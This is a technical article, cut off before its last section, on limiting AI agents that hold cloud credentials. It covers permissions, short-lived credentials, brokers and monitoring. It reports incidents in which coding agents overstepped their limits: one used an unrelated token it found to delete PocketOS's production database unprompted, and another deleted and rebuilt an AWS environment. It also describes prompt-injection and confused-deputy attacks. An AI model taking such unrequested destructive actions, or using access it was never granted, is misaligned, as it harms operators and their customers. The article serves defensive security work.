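# Least privilege, audit trails and streaming governance monitors for AI agents with cloud credentials

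## What an AI agent with cloud credentials can do, and the parts that limit it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and making calls to tools and services. Many of those services run in a cloud. A provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out servers, databases and storage, which customers control by sending requests over the internet to an application programming interface (API). A request can start a server or delete a database. Each request needs a credential, a secret or signed token that proves who sent it. An agent with a credential can therefore create, change and destroy real systems, within the limits its owner has set.

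Engineers combine four mechanisms to limit what an agent can do and to detect when it breaks those limits. Permissions determine which requests the cloud will accept. Temporary credentials expire, usually within minutes or hours, so a stolen or forgotten one soon stops working. Encryption keeps stored data unreadable to outsiders, and protected logs keep the record of events intact. Monitors compare a live stream of events with written rules, and raise an alert or intervene when an event breaks one. Most of the ideas behind these mechanisms are decades older than AI agents, and agents make several of their assumptions less reliable.

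### From a model's output to a cloud API call

A language model only produces text, so a program around it has to carry out actions such as stopping a server. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how the work is divided. The developer specifies the available operations and the inputs each one takes. The model responds with a structured request that names an operation and fills in the inputs. The developer's code, or Anthropic's own servers for some tools, then runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which produces either another request or a final answer. A long task may repeat this loop many times.

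When the code runs the operation, it attaches the cloud credential to an API request and sends the request to the provider. The provider receives an ordinary request, much like one from a person or a nightly script.

The provider then checks who sent the request (authentication) and whether the sender has permission to do what it asks (authorization). The sender is called a principal, which is any identity (a person, a program or an agent) that a cloud can authenticate and give permissions to. AWS's *How IAM works*, which documents its access control service, lists what AWS considers when authorizing a request: the action, the resource, the principal and its policies, circumstances such as the network address and the time, and facts about the resource such as a server's tags. AWS refuses every request by default and accepts one only if the policies allow all of it.

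That list does not include the request's purpose. A provider could require the agent to state one, but an agent that had misread its task would state the wrong purpose.

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, which is reserved for tests. It ran into a credential mismatch, found an unrelated token for the cloud provider Railway, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Nobody had asked for the deletion, which took nine seconds by the founder's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's explanation that the API accepted the request because it carried a valid token,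 as it would have accepted a command from a deployment script. The token covered everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project. The founder at first reported three months of bookings lost, but Railway later recovered the data.

PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into the agent's configuration, but they did not help. Such rules are part of the model's input, and the model might ignore them. The cloud, however, evaluates permissions outside the model, and nothing the model writes can change the result.

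In that evaluation, the policy engine decides whether a request meets the written rules, and the enforcement point allows or blocks it accordingly. The *Glossary* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction. AWS does both for requests to its own services, in what it calls its enforcement code. Customers can also add their own enforcement point between the agent and its tools to stop a request before it is sent to the cloud.

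The provider and the customer also keep records. An audit trail is a lasting record from which a reviewer can reconstruct who did what, for whom and with what permission. It depends on the agent having its own identity. If an engineer lends the agent a personal login, the trail lists everything the agent does under the engineer's name. This is one reason NIST's August 2026 post on agent identity, *Back to the Future*, warns against shared credentials.

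### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The main rule for setting permissions, least privilege, dates from 1975, when *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, proposed that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or an error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely, and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. A credential's reach is the set of actions and resources it allows, whether or not the task needs them. Under least privilege, that reach should match what the task needs.

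Two of their other principles apply directly to cloud agents. Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies all access except what it explicitly grants. Mistakes then tend to block legitimate actions, and users complain at once. If a system instead allows everything it doesn't explicitly prohibit, mistakes tend to let through actions it should block, and normal use may never expose them. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Railway's safeguards had a gap of this kind because deletions through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect at once.

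Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and least privilege leaves one kind of misuse partly open. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a loss at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates users' code for the machine, had permission to write to any file in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

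The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not indicate which one a given write relied on. A confused deputy is a trusted program that misuses its authority for someone else in this way. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes the cloud version, in which an entity without permission for an action gets a more privileged entity to perform it.

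Narrower permissions would have protected Tymshare's billing file but not removed the fault. A compiler allowed to write only to its statistics file could still have overwritten that file when a user named it as the output file. Hardy instead proposed capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify one object and grant access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write there using only the user's authority.

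An agent with cloud credentials is in the same position as the compiler, but outsiders have far more ways to influence it. The compiler took a file name from its user, whereas an agent takes in emails, documents and API responses, any of which may contain instructions planted for a model to read. This technique is called prompt injection. Hartman points out in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that planted text can make an agent use its legitimate credentials for an attacker's ends without setting off traditional security controls. The resulting requests all come from a real principal that has permission to make them.

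In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published joint guidance on AI agents. One of them, the US infrastructure security agency CISA (2026), named privilege escalation (gaining more permissions than the owner granted) and gaps in accountability among the risks. TechInformed reports that the guidance also includes a confused deputy scenario.

According to published accounts, the PocketOS deletion was a different kind of failure, because no outsider steered the agent. The agent found access that nobody had meant it to have and used it to make a deletion that nobody wanted. A defence aimed only at planted instructions would have missed this, but a narrowly scoped token limits the damage in both cases.

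### What changes when the program chooses its own steps

A deployment script makes the same calls in the same order each time, so an engineer can read it, list the permissions it needs and grant only those. An agent chooses its calls at run time in response to earlier results, so no such list exists in advance. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable at deployment. The project that grew out of the paper was still soliciting comments in November 2026, according to *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page at NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs it.

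The permissions an agent needs also change between tasks. In Hartman's example, an agent reads a database for one operation and writes to a deployment pipeline for the next, so a fixed policy that covers both grants more access than either operation needs. Permissions also combine across services. An agent with a limited credential for a code repository and another for email can copy a secret out of the repository and send it to a stranger, which neither credential would allow alone.

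NIST notes that agents may try several paths to a goal, and that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit a vulnerability or use an orphaned credential, one that its owner has left unattended. The PocketOS agent got its token in much this way. An administrator who wants to limit an agent therefore has to consider every credential the agent could find, as well as the one it received.

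No person could have read and stopped a deletion that took nine seconds unless the system had held the request for approval. But holding every request doesn't work either, because people who face constant approval prompts learn to click "allow" to keep the work moving, which NIST calls consent fatigue. Human approval is most useful for a few consequential actions, and automatic checks have to handle the rest.

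### One request through the whole chain

A control on an agent can do three different jobs. Prevention stops a forbidden action from happening. Detection alerts a person or a program to the action while it is under way, or soon enough afterwards to respond. Reconstruction lets a reviewer establish later who did what, for whom and with what permission.

Least privilege, audit trails and streaming governance monitors are poor substitutes for one another. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether reliably recording a break-in could replace preventing it. They compared the idea to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get the papers but the wrecked cabinet reveals the theft. They observed that computer systems seldom relied on this approach because an intrusion usually leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the traces inside the machine.

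Suppose a company runs 100 servers in one cloud account. One has been idle for weeks, and an engineer asks a maintenance agent to shut it down. If the agent's credential allows it to stop or delete any server in the account, it permits 200 combinations of action and server, and the task needs only one. In a well-configured account, the request goes through eight parts.

1. Identity. An administrator has given the agent a principal of its own. This lets the cloud turn away callers who cannot prove that they are the agent, but when the real agent makes a mistake, identity only puts the right name on it.

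2. Permission. A policy attached to the principal allows it to stop the idle server and nothing else. The policy prevents a stop request for any of the other 99 from succeeding; if the "idle" server turns out to run the yearly accounts, stopping it is within the rules and will merely appear in the record.

3. Credential. The cloud issues the agent a temporary credential that carries this permission. Expiry prevents anyone from using a leaked copy next week, while a thief who uses it within the hour will appear in the record as the agent.

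4. Action. The agent's program sends the stop request, the policy engine approves it and the enforcement point lets it through. A refusal here is the last chance to keep the server running, and from then on the cloud can only record that it stopped.

5. Log record. The cloud writes an entry with the principal, the action, the server, the time and the outcome. The entry prevents nothing; if nobody can alter it, it makes reconstruction possible.

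6. Stream. A copy of the entry travels on as a governance event, a structured record of an agent's operation with the facts that the rules need. The stream cannot prevent the stop that it reports, but a record that arrives within seconds can serve detection, and one that arrives the next morning is often good only for reconstruction.

7. Monitor. A streaming governance monitor checks each event as it arrives against rules such as "one server per maintenance task" and records a verdict, for example allow, deny, flag or escalate. A monitor that receives requests before they run can prevent a violation, whereas one that reads the log, as here, can only record the first wrong stop and raise the alarm.

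8. Response. If the agent has stopped a second server, a person or a program revokes its permissions and starts the server again. This prevents a third stop, but the second has already happened, and the response can only repair it and add the repair to the record.

Some actions are easier to undo than others. An operator can restart a stopped server in minutes, but a deleted volume may be gone for good, in which case even an alert one second after the deletion comes too late. After the PocketOS incident, Railway began holding volumes deleted through the API for 48 hours before removing them (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). An agent can still send the delete request, but whoever notices the deletion has two days to reverse it.

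## How permissions limit an agent

Several policies, often written by different people at different times, usually apply to one request, and what the agent can do depends on how the cloud provider combines them.

### How AWS decides on one request

Suppose the idle server is number 37 of the 100, and the maintenance agent asks AWS to stop it. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, AWS first authenticates the sender, then uses the details of the request to find the policies that apply, and finally evaluates those policies.

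The agent acts through a role, an identity that a program can take on for a limited session. The role policy lists what the role may do. A permission boundary sets a maximum for the role, even if its policy allows more. The program that starts a session can supply a session policy, which narrows the permissions for that session only. Organization limits cover whole accounts, and AWS has one kind for the principals in an account and another for its resources.

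AWS (2025) gives the order of evaluation. AWS first searches all these policies for a statement that explicitly denies the request, and a single match means refusal. It then looks for permission in the organization limits, the role policy, the boundary and the session policy, and refuses if any of them fails to allow the request. If the customer has set no organization limits, boundary or session policy, AWS skips that step. As a formula:

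allowed = (role policy ∩ permission boundary ∩ session policy ∩ organization limits) − explicit denials

The symbol ∩ means the permissions common to both sides. Suppose the role policy lets the agent stop or delete any of the 100 servers, the boundary lets it start or stop any server, and the session policy permits every action, but only on server 37. If the organization limits permit everything and no policy denies anything, the agent can only stop server 37, even though each policy alone permits more.

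A permissions boundary does not grant any permissions. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user named Shirley has a policy that lets her create new users and a boundary that covers only other services, such as storage. The policy and the boundary have no permissions in common, so she can't do anything.

The formula leaves out resource policies, which are attached to a resource such as a storage bucket and name who may use it. Within one account, permission from either the role policy or the resource policy is usually enough, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025). If the resource policy names the agent's role, the boundary and the session policy still apply. If it names the individual session, AWS allows the request even when the role policy, the boundary and the session policy all omit it. An administrator could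 also easily bypass the boundary and the session policy without noticing, by writing a resource policy that admits everyone and then uses a condition to narrow access to the agent's role.

With ∪ for "either of these", the fuller formula for one account is:

allowed = organization limits ∩ [((role policy ∪ grants to the role) ∩ permission boundary ∩ session policy) ∪ grants to the session] − explicit denials

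Explicit denials override every one of these grants, which makes them the safest way to write a limit that must always hold.

Encryption keys and roles are exceptions that make access harder to get. A principal can use a key or take on a role only if the key's own policy or the role's trust policy allows it, whatever the principal's role policy allows. Requests from another account follow separate rules. An account's root user starts with full access instead of none, so an agent should never hold the root user's credentials.

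Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure also refuse requests by default, but they organise grants differently. An administrator gives a principal a role at some level of a hierarchy, such as a project, a subscription or a single server, and the grant extends to everything below that level. Permission to stop servers in a project of 100 therefore covers all of them, and adding a narrower grant for one server does not remove access to the other 99. Google Cloud lets customers write deny policies, which it checks before any grants. Azure offers locks that prevent a resource from being deleted, whatever the caller's role, until someone with enough authority removes the lock.

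### A policy for one idle server

On AWS, this role policy lets the agent stop server 37 during one particular hour:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:StopInstances",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:eu-west-1:111122223333:instance/i-0a1b2c3d4e5f60037",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": {
        "aws:ResourceTag/AgentMayStop": "yes",
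        "aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0a1b2c3d"
      },
      "DateGreaterThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-07T18:00:00Z"},
      "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-12-07T19:00:00Z"}
    }
  }]
}
```

Without these limits, the agent had 200 possible combinations of action and server. Suppose eight of the servers have the tag, a label that administrators attach to resources.

| Limit added | Combinations left | Circumstances |
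|---|---|---|
| None (stop or delete any server) | 200 | Any network, any time |
| Action: stop only | 100 | Any network, any time |
| Tag: AgentMayStop is "yes" | 8 | Any network, any time |
| Resource: server 37 | 1 | Any network, any time |
| Network: the company's private network | 1 | One network, any time |
| Time: 18:00 to 19:00 on 7 December | 1 | One network, one hour |

The network and time conditions leave the count at one, but they make a leaked credential less useful, and AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* includes such conditions for that reason. The policy already names the server, but also requiring the tag lets the server's owner block the agent by removing the tag, without changing the policy.

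If a policy relied on the tag alone, an agent that could edit tags could put "yes" on the other 92 servers and then stop all of them. The policy above names a single server and gives no permission to edit tags.

### Rules based on roles and on attributes

Under role-based rules, a principal's permissions depend on its role. Attribute-based rules compare facts about the principal, the resource and the circumstances, as the tag condition does. Role-based rules are easier to review, because an administrator can see what a role permits by reading it, but they become unwieldy when many users need slightly different access.

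AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes sales and finance staff sharing one agent that looks up customer records. A single role serves both departments, whereas role-based rules would need a role for each. When an employee signs in, the login service puts the employee's department into a signed token. The agent passes the token to AWS and receives a 15-minute credential tagged with that department. The role's policy allows the agent to read only database rows whose key matches the tag. Text planted in a document can't change the department, because the agent doesn't write the tag and its own role has no access to the database.

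This protection doesn't extend to the document search in the same design. AWS's permission check can't detect which department the agent is searching for, so the agent's code has to add the filter. A bug in that code could expose the other department's documents. For stricter separation, AWS suggests a separate document store for each department.

Policy languages let a company write rules about facts that the cloud's own check doesn't have. Cedar, which AWS created, and Rego, the language of the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent, are two of the best known. A Cedar rule for the maintenance agent could read:

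```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"maintenance",
  action == Action::"stopServer",
  resource
) when {
  resource.idleDays >= 14 &&
  resource.owner == context.requestedBy
};
```

AWS's own check can't take into account how long a server has been idle or which engineer asked for the shutdown, unless somebody copies those facts into tags. The program in front of the agent's tools can supply them. The policy language Cedar omits loops so that software can prove things about a whole set of policies, such as that no agent can ever delete a production database. Rego, another policy language, can search almost any structured data, such as a planned change that affects 40 servers, but this flexibility makes such proofs harder.

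AWS also recommends Cedar for chains of agents that delegate tasks to one another. The last agent in a chain may act beyond what the original user authorised, even with role-based rules in place.

### Whose identity the agent uses

A policy limits an agent only through the identity the agent presents, and developers often lend agents their own. AWS sells a service that gives agents access to its APIs. According to its documentation, the service uses the caller's credentials and needs the same permissions as a direct call. This takes little work, and the agent can't do more than the developer could. But it can do everything the developer could, and the log records its actions under the developer's identity. For both reasons, AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* lists an agent taking on a user's role as a common problem.

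An agent with its own identity can have much less access than any of its users, and an administrator can disable it without locking any users out. It can also become a confused deputy. If the agent can read all customer records and a junior employee can't, the employee may be able to get them by asking the agent.

The agent in the sales and finance example has its own identity and also carries the user's, as signed claims that the agent can't forge. The services it calls can then require both the agent and the user to have permission, so the junior employee can't use the agent to get around their own permissions. This takes more configuration, and every service has to support it. It doesn't help when a schedule or an alarm starts the agent, because there is no user whose permissions could limit it. When there is a user, planted text can still steer the agent towards anything that user is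 allowed to see.

### The Kiro outage

A disputed incident at Amazon shows what can happen when an agent inherits an engineer's access. In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, failed in one region in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times account based on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and it decided to delete the environment and rebuild it. The interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper, AWS treated such tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

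Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company called the event extremely limited, said that no customers had asked about it, and argued that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual work. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

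The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon said the claim that this outage had affected AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Both accounts of the December outage describe a role with too much access. As Amazon says, AWS would have accepted the same request from a person. But an engineer may hold an excessive permission for years without harm because they know what not to delete. An agent that inherits the role may not have that knowledge. In April 2026, AWS itself warned customers that developers' broad permissions rely on human judgment as a safeguard.

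Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A second reviewer can catch a bad deletion, but peer review doesn't narrow the role's permissions.

It is still unclear how often AI tools have contributed to Amazon's outages. Fortune (2026) reported in March that an internal document prepared for a meeting had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI hadn't caused it.

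### What AWS, Microsoft and six agencies recommend

In its April guidance, AWS asks customers to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, whether through a misreading, a reasoning error, planted instructions or a compromised tool. Administrators should therefore ask how much damage a permission could do, as well as whether the agent needs it. AWS recommends giving agents separate roles that are narrower than those of the people they work for. A security team can add a permission boundary to each role, which limits the agent's permissions even if somebody later makes the role policy too broad.

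Some agents will still use a person's role. For these, AWS can mark requests that arrive through its Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which connect agents to cloud services through a common standard. In March 2026, AWS published a sample policy that lets an agent read stored files but denies deletions in marked requests. The developer can still delete files directly, but so can an agent that can run commands on the developer's machine, because those requests reach AWS without the mark. The April guidance acknowledges this gap. To close it, an administrator has to remove the delete permission from the role or remove the agent's command-line access.

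In July 2026, Microsoft recommended giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose. When a job includes both investigation and repair, Microsoft advises separate roles or tools for reading and writing, and extra approval for deletions, exports and changes to privileges. The maintenance agent would check the servers' activity under a role that can't stop them, and need a different role to shut them down.

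Microsoft describes how this separation tends to break down. A team gives an agent a role with broad read access because the work seems harmless. Later they want the agent to fix what it finds, so the team adds more write access than it intended and moves on. Because permissions also combine across systems, Microsoft recommends reviewing all of an agent's permissions together.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six-agency guidance from May 2026, is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. In its main privilege scenario, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges,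 changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action comes from a trusted identity.

In another scenario, a support agent relies on permission decisions stored when it started, and an attacker exploits an outdated approval. The agencies recommend checking permissions on every request. They also recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. A human should approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are. If the agent decided, it would not ask for approval when it misjudged a high-impact action as harmless.

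The PocketOS deletion is better evidence for narrow permissions than these documents, because the agencies' scenarios are hypothetical and none of the documents measures how much its advice reduces harm.

### Permissions set before anyone knows the task

The policy for server 37 could be narrow because the engineer had already chosen the server. Administrators usually write a role before the tasks exist. If the agent may be asked to shut down any of the 100 servers, its role must allow it to stop all of them, and 99 of those permissions are unnecessary during any one task. The tag reduces the excess from 99 to seven, but only if somebody has already identified the idle servers, which may be the work the company wanted the agent to do.

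A company can start with broad permissions, see which ones the agent uses, and remove the rest. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer compares a role's permissions with the activity log and proposes a narrower policy. AWS recommends a review every quarter. This approach works well for permissions that no task uses. For example, if an agent can take two actions on each of 100 servers but never deletes a server, removing the delete permission reduces the possible combinations of action and server from 200 to 100.

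Removing permissions that the log shows as unused has a limited effect, because the log combines many tasks. If an agent stops each of 100 servers once over a year, the log shows that it used all 100 stop permissions, although it never needed more than one at a time. More frequent reviews don't solve this. A review after one week might find that the agent had stopped only three servers, but removing the other 97 permissions would make next week's tasks fail.

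An unused permission may be one that the agent will soon need. AWS warns that reviewers on the annual schedule common for human accounts can't tell such permissions from unneeded ones, since agents gain new tools and instructions much faster than people change jobs. If a reviewer removes too much, the agent's requests start to fail, and a hurried administrator may grant more access than the agent had before. AWS lists this reactive expansion as a common problem because permissions accumulate without any single review catching the growth.

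The activity log can mislead reviewers too. It counts a mistaken deletion as use of a permission, just like a necessary one. It can also miss calls that agents make through AWS's own MCP servers, which AWS says appear only if the customer has turned on an additional type of logging. Without that logging, a permission the agent uses every day could look unused.

Log reviews are a good way to remove permissions that the agent's job never requires. But if a role lets the agent shut down 100 servers and an engineer needs only one shut down, the other 99 can't be excluded until the engineer names the server. The role already exists by then, so the permissions have to be narrowed when the agent gets its credential.

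## How temporary credentials are issued, narrowed and revoked

Once the engineer has named server 37, a program can request a credential that lets the agent stop that server and do nothing else. On AWS, the Security Token Service (STS) issues these credentials. The main request is AssumeRole, in which the caller takes on a role.

### One credential for server 37

The agent should not make this request itself. The session policy that narrows the credential is an optional part of the request, so an agent that could call STS directly could leave it out and receive everything the role allows. Suppose instead that the company runs a small issuing program, which reads the server's name from the engineer's ticket. Its request could look like this:

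```
aws sts assume-role \
  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/server-maintenance \
  --role-session-name idle-server-37 \
  --source-identity dana@example.com \
  --tags Key=Task,Value=idle-server-37 \
  --duration-seconds 900 \
  --policy file://stop-server-37.json
```

The issuing program signs the request with its own credential, which AWS supplies to the machine it runs on. STS checks that signature and then the role's trust policy. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, the trust policy can set conditions, such as requiring the caller to name the person behind the request.

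STS returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token. The agent's program signs later requests with the secret key and includes the session token, which ties each request to this session. Under the permission formula, this session can stop only server 37, even if the role can stop all 100.

The 900 seconds (15 minutes) in the request is the shortest lifetime STS offers. The default is one hour. An administrator sets a maximum for each role, between one and 12 hours, and a request for a longer session fails. When a program uses one role's credential to take on another role, which is called role chaining, STS limits the session to one hour whatever the role's maximum. This limit applies to the agent's sessions if the issuing program itself runs under a role.

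A session policy can contain at most 2,048 characters. A policy that lets the agent stop server 37 needs about 165, but one that lists servers by their full names reaches the limit after about 29 servers. For a task that covers 60 servers, the issuing program would have to select them by tag or request several credentials. AWS also compresses the policies and tags into a format with its own size limit, so a request can fail even when the policy text is within the character limit.

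Many programs on AWS never make this request. *Methods to assume a role* explains that AWS servers and functions receive temporary credentials automatically, and AWS keeps replacing them so the program always has a valid set. To add a session policy or tags, the program has to assume the role again. An agent that uses its server's credentials therefore has the role's full permissions for as long as the server runs, even though each credential expires.

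### Proving which program is asking

A program outside AWS has no AWS-issued machine credential to sign with. Storing a permanent AWS key beside the program would bring back the long-lived secret that temporary credentials are supposed to replace.

Workload identity systems check the program itself before issuing it a credential. SPIFFE is one framework for giving programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE examines the machine and then the process making the request, a step called attestation. If both match what an administrator has registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or signed token containing the program's name. AWS's Security Token Service (STS) can exchange a signed token from an outside identity provider for temporary credentials for a role, so a company that registers SPIRE as such a provider doesn't need to store an AWS key.

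*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) applies SPIFFE to agents. Each agent session gets an identity whose name includes the user and the session. The identity lasts an hour by default, and the agent has to pass the checks again to get another. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), also classes an agent as a workload, meaning a running program with its own identity.

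Attestation verifies which program is running, but it can't detect what the model has read. An agent therefore passes the same checks after reading planted instructions as it did before.

### Keeping the engineer's name on the request

A reviewer can't tell from the agent's identity which engineer asked for the shutdown. AWS has two fields that can record this. One is the source identity, a short text, such as an email address, that stays with the session and any further roles it takes on. AWS writes it to the activity log, and a trust policy can require it.

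Session tags are labels that policies can check, like the department tag that separated the sales and finance staff. A session can have up to 50 tags. A tag disappears when the session takes on another role, unless the caller has marked it as transitive. STS rejects any request further along the chain to replace a transitive tag's value.

Both fields are only as reliable as the program that fills them in. If the agent could write its own source identity, text planted by an attacker could cause it to enter someone else's name. The issuing program should therefore take the name from a verified login. Administrators can also restrict which tags a caller may set.

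These fields work only within AWS. When a task continues in a code repository or a ticketing system, the agent has to present the user's identity in a form that those services accept. OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, has an extension for this called token exchange. The agent's program sends an authorization server one token that represents the user and another that represents the agent. The server returns a new token that can identify both the user and the agent, and that can have fewer permissions and expire sooner than the originals.

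If the agent passes the task to a second agent, another exchange can add the second agent to the token and keep the first agent's name in it. Under the standard, services decide access based only on the user and the current agent. The earlier agents' names help a reviewer afterwards but don't restrict the request.

In *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, Sweeney (2026) argues that the OAuth extensions each solve part of the problem but that no specification yet combines them for agents, and proposes a way to do so. The draft is an individual submission, and its IETF record lists no stream, the route by which a draft becomes a published standard.

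### Exposure in server-hours

One rough way to compare credentials is to multiply the number of servers a credential covers by the hours it remains valid.

| Credential covers | Valid for | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 servers | 24 hours | 2,400 server-hours |
| 100 servers | 15 minutes | 25 server-hours |
| Server 37 | 24 hours | 24 server-hours |
| Server 37 | 15 minutes | 0.25 server-hours |

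The last credential has 9,600 times less exposure than the first, because its scope is 100 times narrower and its lifetime is 96 times shorter. No single STS session lasts 24 hours, but a server whose credentials AWS keeps renewing has the same exposure over a day.

Lifetime and scope are almost equal factors in the arithmetic, but a narrower scope helps against both theft and mistakes by the agent, while a shorter lifetime mostly helps against theft, because a thief may not find a leaked credential until hours or days later. A shorter lifetime does much less against the agent's mistakes because the agent uses its credential within seconds of receiving it.

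### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. The coding agent tried to fix a credential mismatch in staging by deleting a storage volume, using a token from a file unrelated to its task.

Crane's company, PocketOS, had created that token to add and remove web domains. Crane wrote that nobody there knew it could also delete volumes, and that Railway didn't warn them when they created it. A single request deleted the production database and its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

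On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored the old backup, but its newest customers were missing from it, although the payment service was still billing them.

Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. On Monday, 27 April, the chief executive told Crane that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable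 in the customer's dashboard.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action.

Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it had full control. Railway disagrees, and it did offer narrower types. Its *Public API* describes the project token as limited to one environment. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating PocketOS's account-wide token didn't make clear which type to choose.

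A project token might not have prevented the deletion either, because it limits where a program can act, not which operations it can perform. If PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live service, it would have created a token for the production environment, which might also have been able to delete the production volume. The agent's deletion request would have failed with a token that could only change domains.

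A short lifetime would have made no difference once the agent had a working token. The deletion took nine seconds, and a fifteen-minute credential lasts 100 times as long. At that pace, a maintenance agent with permission to delete all 100 servers could delete them one after another before its credential expired.

A short expiry could still have helped earlier. The agent found a long-lived token in a file, and a 15-minute token would almost certainly have expired by then. But if somebody had created a 15-minute token with the same permissions just before the task, the agent could have used it in the same way.

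### Brokers that keep the secret from the agent

If the agent's machine never holds the secret, the agent can't find it in a file. A credential broker is a service that obtains or holds credentials for an agent and decides when they may be used. Hartman's CB4A is a detailed design for one.

CB4A splits the broker into two components. The first decides whether to approve requests and has no access to secrets. The second obtains credentials and acts only on signed approvals from the first. An attacker who breaks into the first component gets no secrets from it, and one who breaks into the second can't approve new requests.

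The agent submits a signed form stating the service, action, resource and reason. The broker bases its decision on the agent's identity, the written rules and the agent's usual pattern of requests. It logs the reason but ignores it when deciding, because a manipulated agent could write a persuasive one.

The broker can then give the agent access in several ways. It can act as a proxy, which receives the agent's API request, adds the real credential, forwards the request and returns the response. The agent never holds the credential, and the method works even with services that offer only permanent keys. But every call takes longer, and the agent can't work when the proxy is down.

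Hartman prefers a broker that obtains a short-lived token and gives it to the agent, which then calls the service directly. On AWS, the broker would use AssumeRole, much like the issuing program for server 37. The agent holds a real credential for a short time, but the broker doesn't have to handle every call.

For older services that support neither short-lived tokens nor a convenient proxy, the broker can hand over the permanent key and schedule its cancellation. Hartman advises against this for new systems because the key stays valid indefinitely if the cancellation fails.

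In an article explaining the design, Hartman gives the example of an AWS token that lets an agent read performance data for 60 seconds. STS can't issue such a token because the shortest lifetime it allows is 15 minutes. A broker could get much the same result by writing an end time into the session policy, so that AWS would refuse requests after 60 seconds even though the credential had not expired.

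CB4A also makes stolen tokens harder to use. The agent generates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the broker ties the token to the public one. The agent must sign every call with the private key, so a thief can use the token only if they copy that key too.

Hartman's draft is an individual submission from March 2026 that expires on 30 September, and the IETF had not adopted it when it appeared. It describes an architecture and a list of threats but reports no trial of either, so how well the whole design works in practice is still unknown.

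### How brokers fail

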